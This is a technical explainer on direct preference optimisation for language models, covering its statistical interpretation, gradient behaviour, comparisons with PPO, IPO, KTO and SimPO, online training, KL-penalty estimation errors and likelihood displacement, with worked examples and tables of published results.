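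*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) explicitly models the number of labellers who choose an answer as a binomial count, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Suppose 100 labellers compare the two moon-landing answers and 73 pick the rocket answer. The maximum likelihood estimate of its chance of being picked is 73%. DPO reaches that estimate when the rocket answer's implicit reward is about 1 higher than the Apollo answer's.

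The policy that produces this gap depends on β. If these are the only two answers and the reference model gives each of them 50%, the results are:

| β | Estimated share of labellers who prefer the rocket answer | Probability that the policy writes the rocket answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 62% |
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 99.995% |

All three policies fit the choices equally well, so a developer cannot use preference data to decide which β to use, however much data they collect. The two percentages agree at β = 1 only because the reference model gives the answers equal probability.

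DPO therefore satisfies the estimation claim, but the population claim does not follow. At β = 0.1, the policy writes the rocket answer 99.995% of the time, although more than a quarter of labellers prefer the other one. That percentage is not an estimate of how often people write or choose the rocket answer.

### What one training pair does

Training follows the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the network's weights would raise the loss fastest. The program moves the weights the opposite way. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward, the gradient for a pair in which the labeller preferred y₁ is

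−β · σ( r̂(y₂) − r̂(y₁) ) · [ ∇log q(y₁) − ∇log q(y₂) ]

The bracket contains the directions that raise the log probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the rejected one. The logistic factor weights each example by the probability that the current model gives to the choice the labeller didn't make, so pairs the model predicts badly have more influence. The factor β scales the whole step.

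This example uses one pair of answers and β = 0.1. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log ratios are 0, and so is the margin (the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's). The model therefore gives the labeller's choice a probability of 50%, the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693, and the weight is 0.5.

Now suppose training raises the preferred answer's log probability by 10 and lowers the rejected answer's by 10. The log-ratio difference is 20 and the margin is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The loss falls to 0.127 and the weight falls to 0.119, about a quarter of what it was.

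| Log-ratio difference | Margin at β = 0.1 | Predicted chance of the labeller's choice | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | −2 | 12% | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 40 | 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.018 |

A difference of 20 multiplies the odds between the two answers by about 485 million. Small changes per token can produce this, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If each answer has 100 tokens, the difference reaches 20 when token probabilities rise by about 10% on average in one answer and fall by about 10% in the other.

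The weights also explain how DPO arrives at 73% in the moon-landing example. At a margin of 1, each of the 73 choices for the rocket answer has a weight of about 0.27, and each of the 27 choices for Apollo has a weight of about 0.73. The total weight is the same on both sides, so training stops moving the margin.

Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method that raises the log probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones without this weighting. On a summarisation task, the model wrote a few words and then kept repeating "when". They attribute this to unconstrained minimisation. A rejected answer's log probability can fall without limit, and the method keeps pushing it down just as hard after the model ranks the pair correctly.

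### Which reward the data identify

Adding a constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the tilted distribution. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt because labellers compare only answers to the same prompt. The overall level of reward for each prompt is therefore not identifiable from preferences, meaning that different levels predict exactly the same data.

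Rafailov and colleagues prove this and call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by such constants. The missing level does not harm training. It also arises when developers train separate reward models, and they often set the level by normalising the rewards to average zero.

DPO instead fixes it by requiring Z = 1. If the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, exactly one reward in each class of equivalent rewards meets this requirement, and it is the only one that has the form of an implicit reward. In the moon-landing example at β = 1, rewards of 1 and 0 give log Z = 0.62. Subtracting 0.62 from both gives implicit rewards of 0.38 and −0.62, which still differ by 1.

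This limits the claim in the paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The implicit reward can be used to rank answers to the same prompt, but not to compare answers to different prompts. If a poem has an implicit reward of 3 and an explanation of the moon landing has one of 1, labellers wouldn't necessarily think the poem was better.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

Under ideal conditions, DPO and RLHF produce the same policy, which is the best one for the labellers' true reward. The derivation relies on four assumptions that real training only partly satisfies.

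DPO depends on the assumption that labellers' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. If most labellers prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices. The reward model in RLHF usually relies on the same assumption, so a violation harms both methods and doesn't by itself make DPO worse than RLHF.

The network must also be able to express the optimal policy. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the derivation treats the policy as a table with a separate adjustable probability for every answer to every prompt, whereas a language model has far fewer parameters than such a table needs. They show that, with unlimited data, DPO selects from the implicit rewards the network can express the one whose predicted choices are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the dataset. If the network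 can express the true reward, those weights don't matter and the result is the RLHF policy. Otherwise, the result depends on which comparisons the developers collected.

Another condition is that the preference pairs cover the answers the policy could give, because the DPO loss has no term for an answer that appears in no pair. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers. The reference model gives the first two 50% each and the third 0%, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a labeller preferred the first to the second. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the second answer has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first answer 10% and the third 90% minimises it. RLHF would never produce that policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

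The problem doesn't depend on the exact zero, which a softmax never outputs and which Rafailov and colleagues' proof rules out. In RLHF the policy generates answers during training, so the KL penalty applies to whatever it starts to write, whereas DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on answers in the dataset. Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on eight prompts and eight possible answers, with preference data for only some of the pairs. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The separate reward model also scored some answers outside the data too highly, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect on the policy.

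Finally, there has to be enough data. If a pair has only one label, the maximum likelihood estimate of the chance that the winner is preferred is 100%, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. A sensible estimate then depends on the network treating similar pairs alike and on training stopping before the margin grows too large.

DPO may also need more data than a separate reward model. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove this for a constructed task in which answers have two tokens and the reward depends on only a small number, k, of the d features. With n comparisons, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks roughly as k · log d / n, while DPO's shrinks only as d / n. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, these rates are about 69/n and 1,000/n, ignoring constants.

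The gap arises because a reward model scores finished answers, whereas a policy generates them one token at a time. The right probability for the first token depends on how well the reference model would continue from it, so a simple reward becomes a complicated target for the policy. Shi and colleagues saw the same tendency in a small experiment with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs. As the number of pairs fell, a separate reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward. The proof covers one artificial task, so we can't infer from it how large the gap is for ordinary preference data.

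### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. They could measure success better on some tasks than on others.

In the most controlled test, GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of film reviews so that the reviews were positive. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. A fine-tuned version of the model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier's scores ranked them to give six preference pairs per opening. Across 22 training runs covering several methods, DPO obtained a higher average reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores.

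The summarisation test used posts from Reddit, human preferences from earlier research and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with summaries written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, both at sampling temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token. PPO's results got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's were more stable. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

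Volunteers, mostly Stanford students, also compared the two methods' summaries directly and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time when asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when also asked to consider concision. Rafailov and colleagues used the second prompt for their main results because, with the first, GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did. That choice is reasonable, but DPO's lead in GPT-4's judgements is small, since it disappears under the first prompt.

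For single-turn dialogue, they trained Pythia-2.8B on a public dataset of 170,000 conversations from Anthropic and used GPT-4 to compare its answers with the preferred answers in the test set. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on those answers. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. This test included no proper comparison with PPO. They couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to outperform the base Pythia model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute.

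The paper's examples also show how GPT-4 could fail as a judge. Asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered nine and then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 instead chose the dataset's preferred answer, 11, calling it direct and accurate.

These results were good evidence that a simple classification loss could compete with reinforcement learning on small models. They were weaker evidence that DPO was better, because the comparison depended heavily on the quality of the PPO runs.

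### Later comparisons with PPO

Xu and colleagues found that careful tuning could reverse the ranking and put PPO ahead of DPO. Before PPO training, a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved 38.6% of introductory programming problems within five attempts. An ordinary PPO set-up with a batch size of 64 reduced this to 18.0%, but larger batches, rescaling of the learning signal and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. In a dialogue comparison using Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's answer 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30% of the time, with ties in the rest.

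The largest gap was on a set of competitive programming problems, where the model could submit ten programs chosen from 1,000 attempts. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, the model before preference training solved 15.2%, and DPO solved none. But PPO learned from test results for programs the policy had just written, while DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. DPO's result therefore shows how badly it can do when trained on answers unlike the model's own, but is weaker evidence of how it would do with better data.

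The same study's safety experiments give more direct evidence that coverage matters. When Xu and colleagues used a reference model trained on a different set of instructions, only 55.4% of the DPO model's answers were safe. Fine-tuning the reference model on safe answers from the preference dataset raised the figure to 71.8%. Repeated rounds of training on new answers, written by the model and labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%. PPO achieved 99.5% without those additions, and its answers were more helpful.

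*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods more closely, using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and preference data for both. Across five datasets and 11 benchmarks, PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety gain came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, on which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four, their safety scores were within a point of each other.

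Choosing better preference data raised scores much more than switching from DPO to PPO did. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

Shi and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed record. They prove that, with unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can express the true reward but the policy can't express the optimum. DPO does at least as well as RLHF when the conditions are reversed, so that the policy can express the optimum but the reward model can't express the true reward. They reproduced both patterns with GPT-2-large by freezing part of either the policy or the reward model. They attribute DPO's better results on film reviews in 2023 to a weak reward model. A weak reward model can't be the whole explanation, because DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the classifier's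 true scores, which must have fallen short during optimisation.

More recent work suggests that how recently the training answers were generated matters more than the choice of loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they generated new answers from the current model. Offline DPO used only answers from the starting model, while online DPO used new ones at every step. The researchers also compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. A program checked answers to mathematics problems, and a reward model scored answers to general requests.

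| Method | New answers from the current model | Accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems | Win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

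Even when the answers were refreshed only every 100 steps, the model scored 58.9% on the mathematics problems. Offline and online DPO use the same loss, so the loss can't explain the difference in their results. Fresh answers keep the comparisons close to what the policy currently writes, which is where the coverage assumption matters most. But developers then lose the convenience of a fixed dataset and again need a reward model or a checker to label new answers during training.

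Automatic labels also weaken the statistical interpretation of DPO. In the mathematics runs, every pair had a correct answer labelled as preferred and an incorrect one labelled as rejected. The true probability of that preference is therefore 100%, which no finite difference in reward can produce under the Bradley–Terry model. The classifier's labels in the 2023 film-review experiment were just as one-sided. With such labels, no finite margin minimises the loss, so the final policy depends on when training stops and how the network generalises, as well as on β. DPO can still train a model well in these cases, but its margins no longer estimate how often labellers disagree.

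## What changes when another preference method is used?

DPO's margins have no finite target when labellers never disagree. Other preference methods treat unanimous labels differently. They also vary in whether they keep a reference model and where their training answers come from. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) defines offline methods as those that draw no new samples from the policy during training.

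| Method | Assumption about the labels | Reference model | Training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Bradley–Terry, in the reward model | Yes | Fresh |
| DPO | Bradley–Terry | Yes | Fixed |
| IPO (identity preference optimisation) | No score behind the choices, only win rates | Yes | Fixed |
| KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) | Each answer is desirable or undesirable | Yes | Fixed |
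| SimPO (simple preference optimisation) | Bradley–Terry with a required margin | No | Fixed |
| Online DPO | Bradley–Terry | Yes, sometimes replaced between rounds | Fresh |

### PPO

In RLHF with PPO, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts β · log( q(y)/a(y) ) from the score. Averaged over the policy's answers, this subtraction is the KL penalty. The critic predicts the score from each point in the answer, and a token's advantage, A, is how much better things went than predicted. PPO then adjusts the weights to raise the average over tokens of

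min( w · A, clip(w, 1−ε, 1+ε) · A )

Here w is the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the answer, and "clip" limits w to the range shown. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a token had a probability of 10%. Raising that probability above 12% brings no further gain if the token's advantage is positive, and lowering it below 8% brings none if the advantage is negative. Clipping limits each step but doesn't change the optimum.

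PPO's loss can be used without generating new answers during training. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, applied it to fixed preference data, with a reward of +1 for every preferred answer and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, Llama-30B. But neither method improved much on supervised fine-tuning in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so their similar results on those models are weak evidence that the methods are equally good.

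### IPO and the finite target

When all labellers prefer the same answer, increasing the DPO margin always improves the fit. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best policy then gives the rejected answer zero probability, whatever the value of β. Small samples make unanimity common. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three labellers will all choose it 51% of the time.

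Azar and colleagues think standard RLHF may suffer less from this problem because developers regularise the reward model. This makes the model underfit the preference data, which keeps its scores finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO doesn't get this benefit because it has no separate reward model.

IPO starts from a more general objective, in which the policy maximises the average of Ψ(chance of beating another answer) minus β times the KL divergence from the reference. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Bradley–Terry holds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1−p)) gives the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. This function grows without limit as p approaches 1. Raising p from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, but raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. IPO uses Ψ(p) = p instead, so an answer's reward is its average chance of beating an answer from the distribution that supplied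 the data, which can't exceed 1.

Write h for the log-ratio difference, log( q(y₁)/a(y₁) ) − log( q(y₂)/a(y₂) ), where the labeller preferred y₁. The loss for one pair, which *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives in a rescaled form, is

loss = ( h − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1 the target for h is 5, which multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by about 148. The loss rises if h goes past the target. If 73 of 100 labellers choose the rocket answer in the moon-landing example, the best h is (0.73 − 0.27)/(2β) = 2.3, and the policy writes that answer 91% of the time. DPO at the same β writes it 99.995% of the time.

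IPO is still a statistical estimator, using least squares instead of maximum likelihood, and its optimum is still a tilted distribution. It can also handle circular preferences. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and the data sample all three equally often, each has an average win rate of 50%, so IPO leaves the reference model unchanged. But an answer's reward depends on which answers it is compared with. A mediocre answer has a high win rate in a dataset full of bad ones, and collecting more data from the same source doesn't correct this. Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO only on small artificial problems, so their experiments illustrate the overfitting argument but don't show how much overfitting matters in a large language model.

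### KTO and single labels

KTO, from Ethayarajh and colleagues, trains on single answers labeled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. These labels are cheaper to collect than comparisons. The shape of the loss function comes from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In that theory, people measure outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and losses weigh more than gains of the same size.

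Write ρ for an answer's log ratio, log( q(y)/a(y) ), and K for the current KL divergence from the reference model, which serves as the reference point. The losses are

desirable answer: λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(ρ − K) ) ]

undesirable answer: λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(K − ρ) ) ]

The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers compensate for having many more labels of one kind. If training makes desirable answers more likely by moving the whole policy away from the reference model, K also rises and the loss barely falls, so the reference point discourages such crude changes. Because computing K exactly would be slow, the program estimates it by matching prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, averaging the log ratios, and replacing a negative result with zero.

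This loss doesn't estimate how many people approve of an answer. Suppose 73% of labels for an answer say "desirable", the two weights are 1, and K stays fixed. With s for σ( β(ρ − K) ), the average loss is

0.73 · (1 − s) + 0.27 · s = 0.73 − 0.46 · s

The loss is lowest at s = 1, just as it would be if everyone approved. The minimum depends only on whether a majority approves, as in the coin-guessing example, where the best guesser always says "heads". In practice the gradient shrinks as s approaches 1, so the result also depends on how long training lasts. Using −log σ in place of 1 − σ would put the minimum at s = 0.73, the actual approval rate.

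Ethayarajh and colleagues tried that logarithmic version on Zephyr, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained further and tested on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. KTO scored 53.5%, the logarithmic version 42.5% and DPO 40.0%. For this model and dataset, the version that estimates approval did much worse than KTO, which doesn't estimate it. One possible reason is that KTO nearly ignores examples that strongly contradict the current policy, many of which may be labelling mistakes. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that KTO may also ignore examples that are difficult but correct.

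KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. With Llama-7B, it outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers. They still conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

They also object that DPO can leave the minority's choice more probable than the majority's. If 60% of labellers prefer A to B and β = 1, this happens whenever the reference model makes B more than 1.5 times as probable as A. But Bayesian updating should sometimes do this, because a strong prior can outweigh weak evidence. The objection is convincing only if the aim is to follow the majority rather than update the reference model.

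### SimPO and the missing prior

A DPO model's implicit rewards can rank two answers correctly while the model is still more likely to write the worse one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the rejected answer 10%. If training changes these to 2% and 5%, the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward but remains less likely. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) notes that such mismatches are common in DPO.

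*SimPO* (2024) removes the reference model and scores each answer by its average log probability per token. With |y| for the number of tokens in an answer, the loss for a pair in which the labeller preferred y₁ is

loss = −log σ( (β/|y₁|) · log q(y₁) − (β/|y₂|) · log q(y₂) − γ )

*MDPO* (2025) explains that dividing by length in SimPO keeps the model from drifting towards longer, lower-quality answers. The number γ is the margin by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the other's. SimPO also needs no memory for a reference model. It consistently outperformed existing methods in its developers' experiments.

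On the Bayesian reading, however, the reference model is the prior, so leaving it out amounts to assuming that all answers are equally likely before any feedback. In the Boris Frump example, the neutral answer has a reward of 3 and the other two have 0. If we ignore the division by length for now, a uniform prior gives the neutral answer 91% at β = 1, compared with 69% under the original prior. This difference is modest because there are only three answers, all of them sensible. Over all possible strings, though, a uniform prior gives a grammatical sentence the same probability as random tokens of the same length. SimPO's objective does not include the starting model, but SimPO models still write good English because training starts from a fine-tuned network and stops before changing it too much.

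SimPO divides an answer's log probability by its length, which takes it further from the tilted distribution. If two answers of 10 and 100 tokens both have an average log probability of −0.5 per token, SimPO scores them equally, although their total probabilities are about 0.7% and 2 × 10⁻²². In a tilted distribution, answers with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the starting model. SimPO doesn't require this, so dividing out the reward doesn't recover the starting model's probabilities.

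The margin also changes the statistical model. If γ = 1.1 and the answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 25% chance of being preferred, which leaves 50% unexplained. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes Rao and Kupper's 1967 extension of Bradley–Terry, in which the win probability has exactly this form and the remaining 50% is the chance of a tie. SimPO trains only on wins, so its γ sets a target gap between the scores and doesn't estimate how often people see no difference.

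DPO datasets usually omit ties, which also contain information. If labellers split evenly, the ideal DPO policy keeps the reference model's ratio between the two answers' probabilities. Chen and colleagues found that adding near-ties to ordinary DPO made translations and summaries worse but kept the policy closer to the reference. When they modelled ties explicitly, they could add the same pairs without losing performance.

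### Fresh answers

In online DPO, the current policy generates several answers to each prompt, a labeller or reward model ranks them, and the best and worst become a new training pair. Iterative DPO does this in large rounds instead of at every step.

If each round uses the latest policy as its reference, the tilts add up. Five rounds at β = 0.5 with the same reward have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1. The β of a single round can therefore make the total departure from the original model look much smaller than it is.

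Online methods, which train on fresh answers sampled from the policy, usually outperform offline ones, even when the reward model learned from the same preference data. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) begin *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by explaining why this is puzzling. Passing the data through a reward model can only lose information about labellers, and sampling from the policy can't create any.

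They prove that online and offline training have the same optima under ideal conditions. The argument is easiest to follow at β = 1, with the KL penalty replaced by a bonus for entropy, which amounts to using a uniform reference:

1. Fit a reward model r to the labellers' choices by maximum likelihood.
2. Find the policy that maximises average reward plus entropy. It gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)).
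3. For any two answers, the difference between the policy's log probabilities equals the difference between their rewards. The policy therefore predicts the same preferences as the reward model.
4. If every available reward model corresponds to an available policy and vice versa, no policy can fit the choices better than this one. Fitting the policy directly gives the same result.

The proof extends to DPO with a reference model, assuming that the network can represent the optimal policies and that optimisation is perfect. When the data allow several optima, the proof shows that both methods have the same set of optima, but not that training will reach the same one.

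The experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* come close to these conditions. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss in every preference-training run. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned network as the policy and learned from the same human choices. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest formed the pair. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred each model's summary to a human-written one, averaged over three runs.

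| Training | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO from the fine-tuned model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the fine-tuned model took the same number of training steps as one pass of offline DPO, so extra training doesn't explain why online DPO did better.

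### Is it easier to judge an answer than to write one?

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good reward model is often simpler than a good policy. For example, recognising a clear summary may be easier than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the first stage of RLHF finds a simple reward model, and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for such rewards. Offline DPO has to search through all policies. The two-token task that Shi and colleagues constructed is an example, with a simple reward and a complicated policy.

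The researchers first tested the idea by generating up to 25 summaries with a policy and keeping the one a reward model scored highest. A reward model much smaller than the policy worked almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one brought no clear improvement. Larger policies did produce better summaries. This suggests that judging summaries takes less capacity than writing them.

The advantage of online training should disappear on tasks where producing a good answer is about as complicated as judging one. One test used two-word summaries, which should be hardly more complicated to write than to judge. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further round of online DPO raised this only to 23.2%. Another test used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a hidden reference summary appear in the right order. Judging perfectly would require knowing the reference, and copying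 it would then give a perfect answer. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but the ROUGE-L result has a simpler explanation. A reward model without access to the hidden summary may give poor feedback, which would remove the benefit of online training on any task. The two-word test is better evidence, though such short answers may also leave less room for improvement. Swamy and colleagues report experiments against five other explanations, including better regularisation and an inherent benefit of online samples, but acknowledge that they can't conclusively rule them out.

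### Coverage

Fixed data can leave part of the policy unconstrained even when every answer appears in a comparison. Suppose a prompt has four possible answers and the dataset compares only A with B and C with D. The DPO loss determines the odds within each pair but not between the pairs. A policy that puts 99% of its probability on C and D can fit the data just as well as one that puts 1% there. When Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a unique optimum, they avoid this problem by assuming that the data can include every answer the reference model could give.

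A separate reward model doesn't remove the gap, because the data don't determine how its scores for A and B compare with those for C and D either. It can only estimate that comparison by generalising from features that the answers share. Having people label new answers gives developers evidence about C against A, whereas labelling them with an unchanged reward model only makes fuller use of its existing estimates. Online training therefore has a different statistical justification with human labels than with a fixed reward model, even when the losses are identical.

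### What open models use

In 2024, developers of open models were already combining DPO with newly generated answers. According to Chen and colleagues, the Llama 3 developers used DPO and discarded pairs whose two answers were similar in quality. The Qwen2 developers sampled several answers from the current policy and used a reward model to select the best and worst for DPO.

The 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training for reasoning by online reinforcement learning with GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no critic. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the dominant approach to improving reasoning in language models. When a program checks the answers, there is no preference probability to estimate, so developers don't have to choose between Bradley–Terry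 and its alternatives. The KL penalty still matters if they keep it, and the usual code for it can depart from the stated objective.

### Does the code optimise the stated penalty?

The KL divergence is an average over all the policy's possible answers, so training programs estimate it from samples. The simplest estimate is the log ratio, log( q(y)/a(y) ). Changing the weights affects the true divergence by changing both the log ratio of each answer and which answers the policy writes. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that code that directly differentiates this estimate captures only the change in the log ratio.

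For the simple estimate, that part averages to zero, because probabilities always sum to one and raising some must lower others. The penalty then adds noise to training and holds nothing back. A popular estimate with less variance is

log( q(y)/a(y) ) + a(y)/q(y) − 1

The KL estimate in GRPO's published pseudocode has the same average as the log ratio, but differentiating it gives the gradient of KL(a‖q), the divergence in the opposite direction. Tang and Munos found this error and warned that others like it might affect open-source libraries, including TRL and Open Instruct.

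Reversing the divergence changes the optimum from the tilted distribution to

q(y) = β · a(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the Frump example, the neutral answer's probability becomes:

| β | Intended penalty | Reversed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 85% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9999999% | 97% |

At small β, the reversed penalty leaves far more probability on low-reward answers. Answers with equal rewards still keep their reference ratio, so if a checker gives only rewards of 0 and 1, the valid answers stay in the base model's proportions. These formulas apply when each answer is treated as a single choice. For answers of many tokens, Tang and Munos show that the usual token-by-token code doesn't follow the gradient of either divergence between whole answers, because it leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones.

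Adding the simple estimate to the reward, as PPO does, gives the correct gradient. Shah and colleagues compared both estimates in both positions by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems.

| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Differentiated in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | Correct gradient, stable training | No penalty on average, unstable in several runs |
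| Lower-variance version | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Wrong gradient, stable training |

The correct version performed better than the other stable version. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training subject. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. Smaller values of β gave better mathematics scores with either version, so the results support computing the penalty correctly but not making it stronger.

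## Why can direct preference optimisation make preferred answers less likely?

Suppose that during DPO training at β = 0.1, the preferred answer's log probability falls by 5 and the rejected answer's falls by 25. The difference between them has grown by 20, so the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127, as it did in the earlier example where the preferred answer gained 10 and the rejected one lost 10. But here the preferred answer has become e⁵ ≈ 148 times less likely. If the two answers started with probabilities of 30% and 20%, they now have 0.2% and almost zero, and the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 50% to 99.8%.

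Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement when training lowers the loss but the average log probability of the preferred answers falls. They call the displacement benign when the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. The DPO loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the difference in log probability between the two answers in each pair.

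### One gradient step

A DPO step moves the weights in the direction g₁ − g₂, where g₁ is the gradient of the preferred answer's log probability and g₂ is the gradient of the rejected answer's. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out what a small step does to each answer. Apart from a positive factor that both share, the log probabilities change by

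preferred answer: ‖g₁‖² − g₁·g₂

rejected answer: g₁·g₂ − ‖g₂‖²

The product g₁·g₂ is positive when changing the weights to favour one answer also favours the other. In a network with only two weights, for example, g₁ could be (1, 0) and g₂ could be (2, 1). The product is then 2, so the log-probability of the preferred answer changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and that of the rejected answer by 2 − 5 = −3. Both fall, but the gap between them widens by 2. The gap always changes by ‖g₁ − g₂‖², which can't be negative.

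Even when the two gradients are closely aligned, a small step can lower the preferred answer's probability only if the rejected answer's gradient, g₂, is longer than the preferred answer's, g₁. Two situations make that likely. The rejected answer may be long, and long answers tend to have large gradients because an answer's gradient is a sum over its tokens. Or the preferred answer may already have a probability close to 1, in which case its gradient is small because the probability has little room to rise.

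The signs can also change during training. When Jian and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO, the log probability of the preferred answers rose slowly and then fell, and the expression for the preferred answer went from positive to negative.

### Similar answers

Other researchers had blamed displacement on long answers, large datasets or the supervised fine-tuning that comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues removed the first two by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. The prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. After supervised fine-tuning on the preferred words, they ran DPO on one pair. The table gives the preferred word's starting and lowest probabilities, averaged over ten prompts.

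| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | "No" after a space; "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

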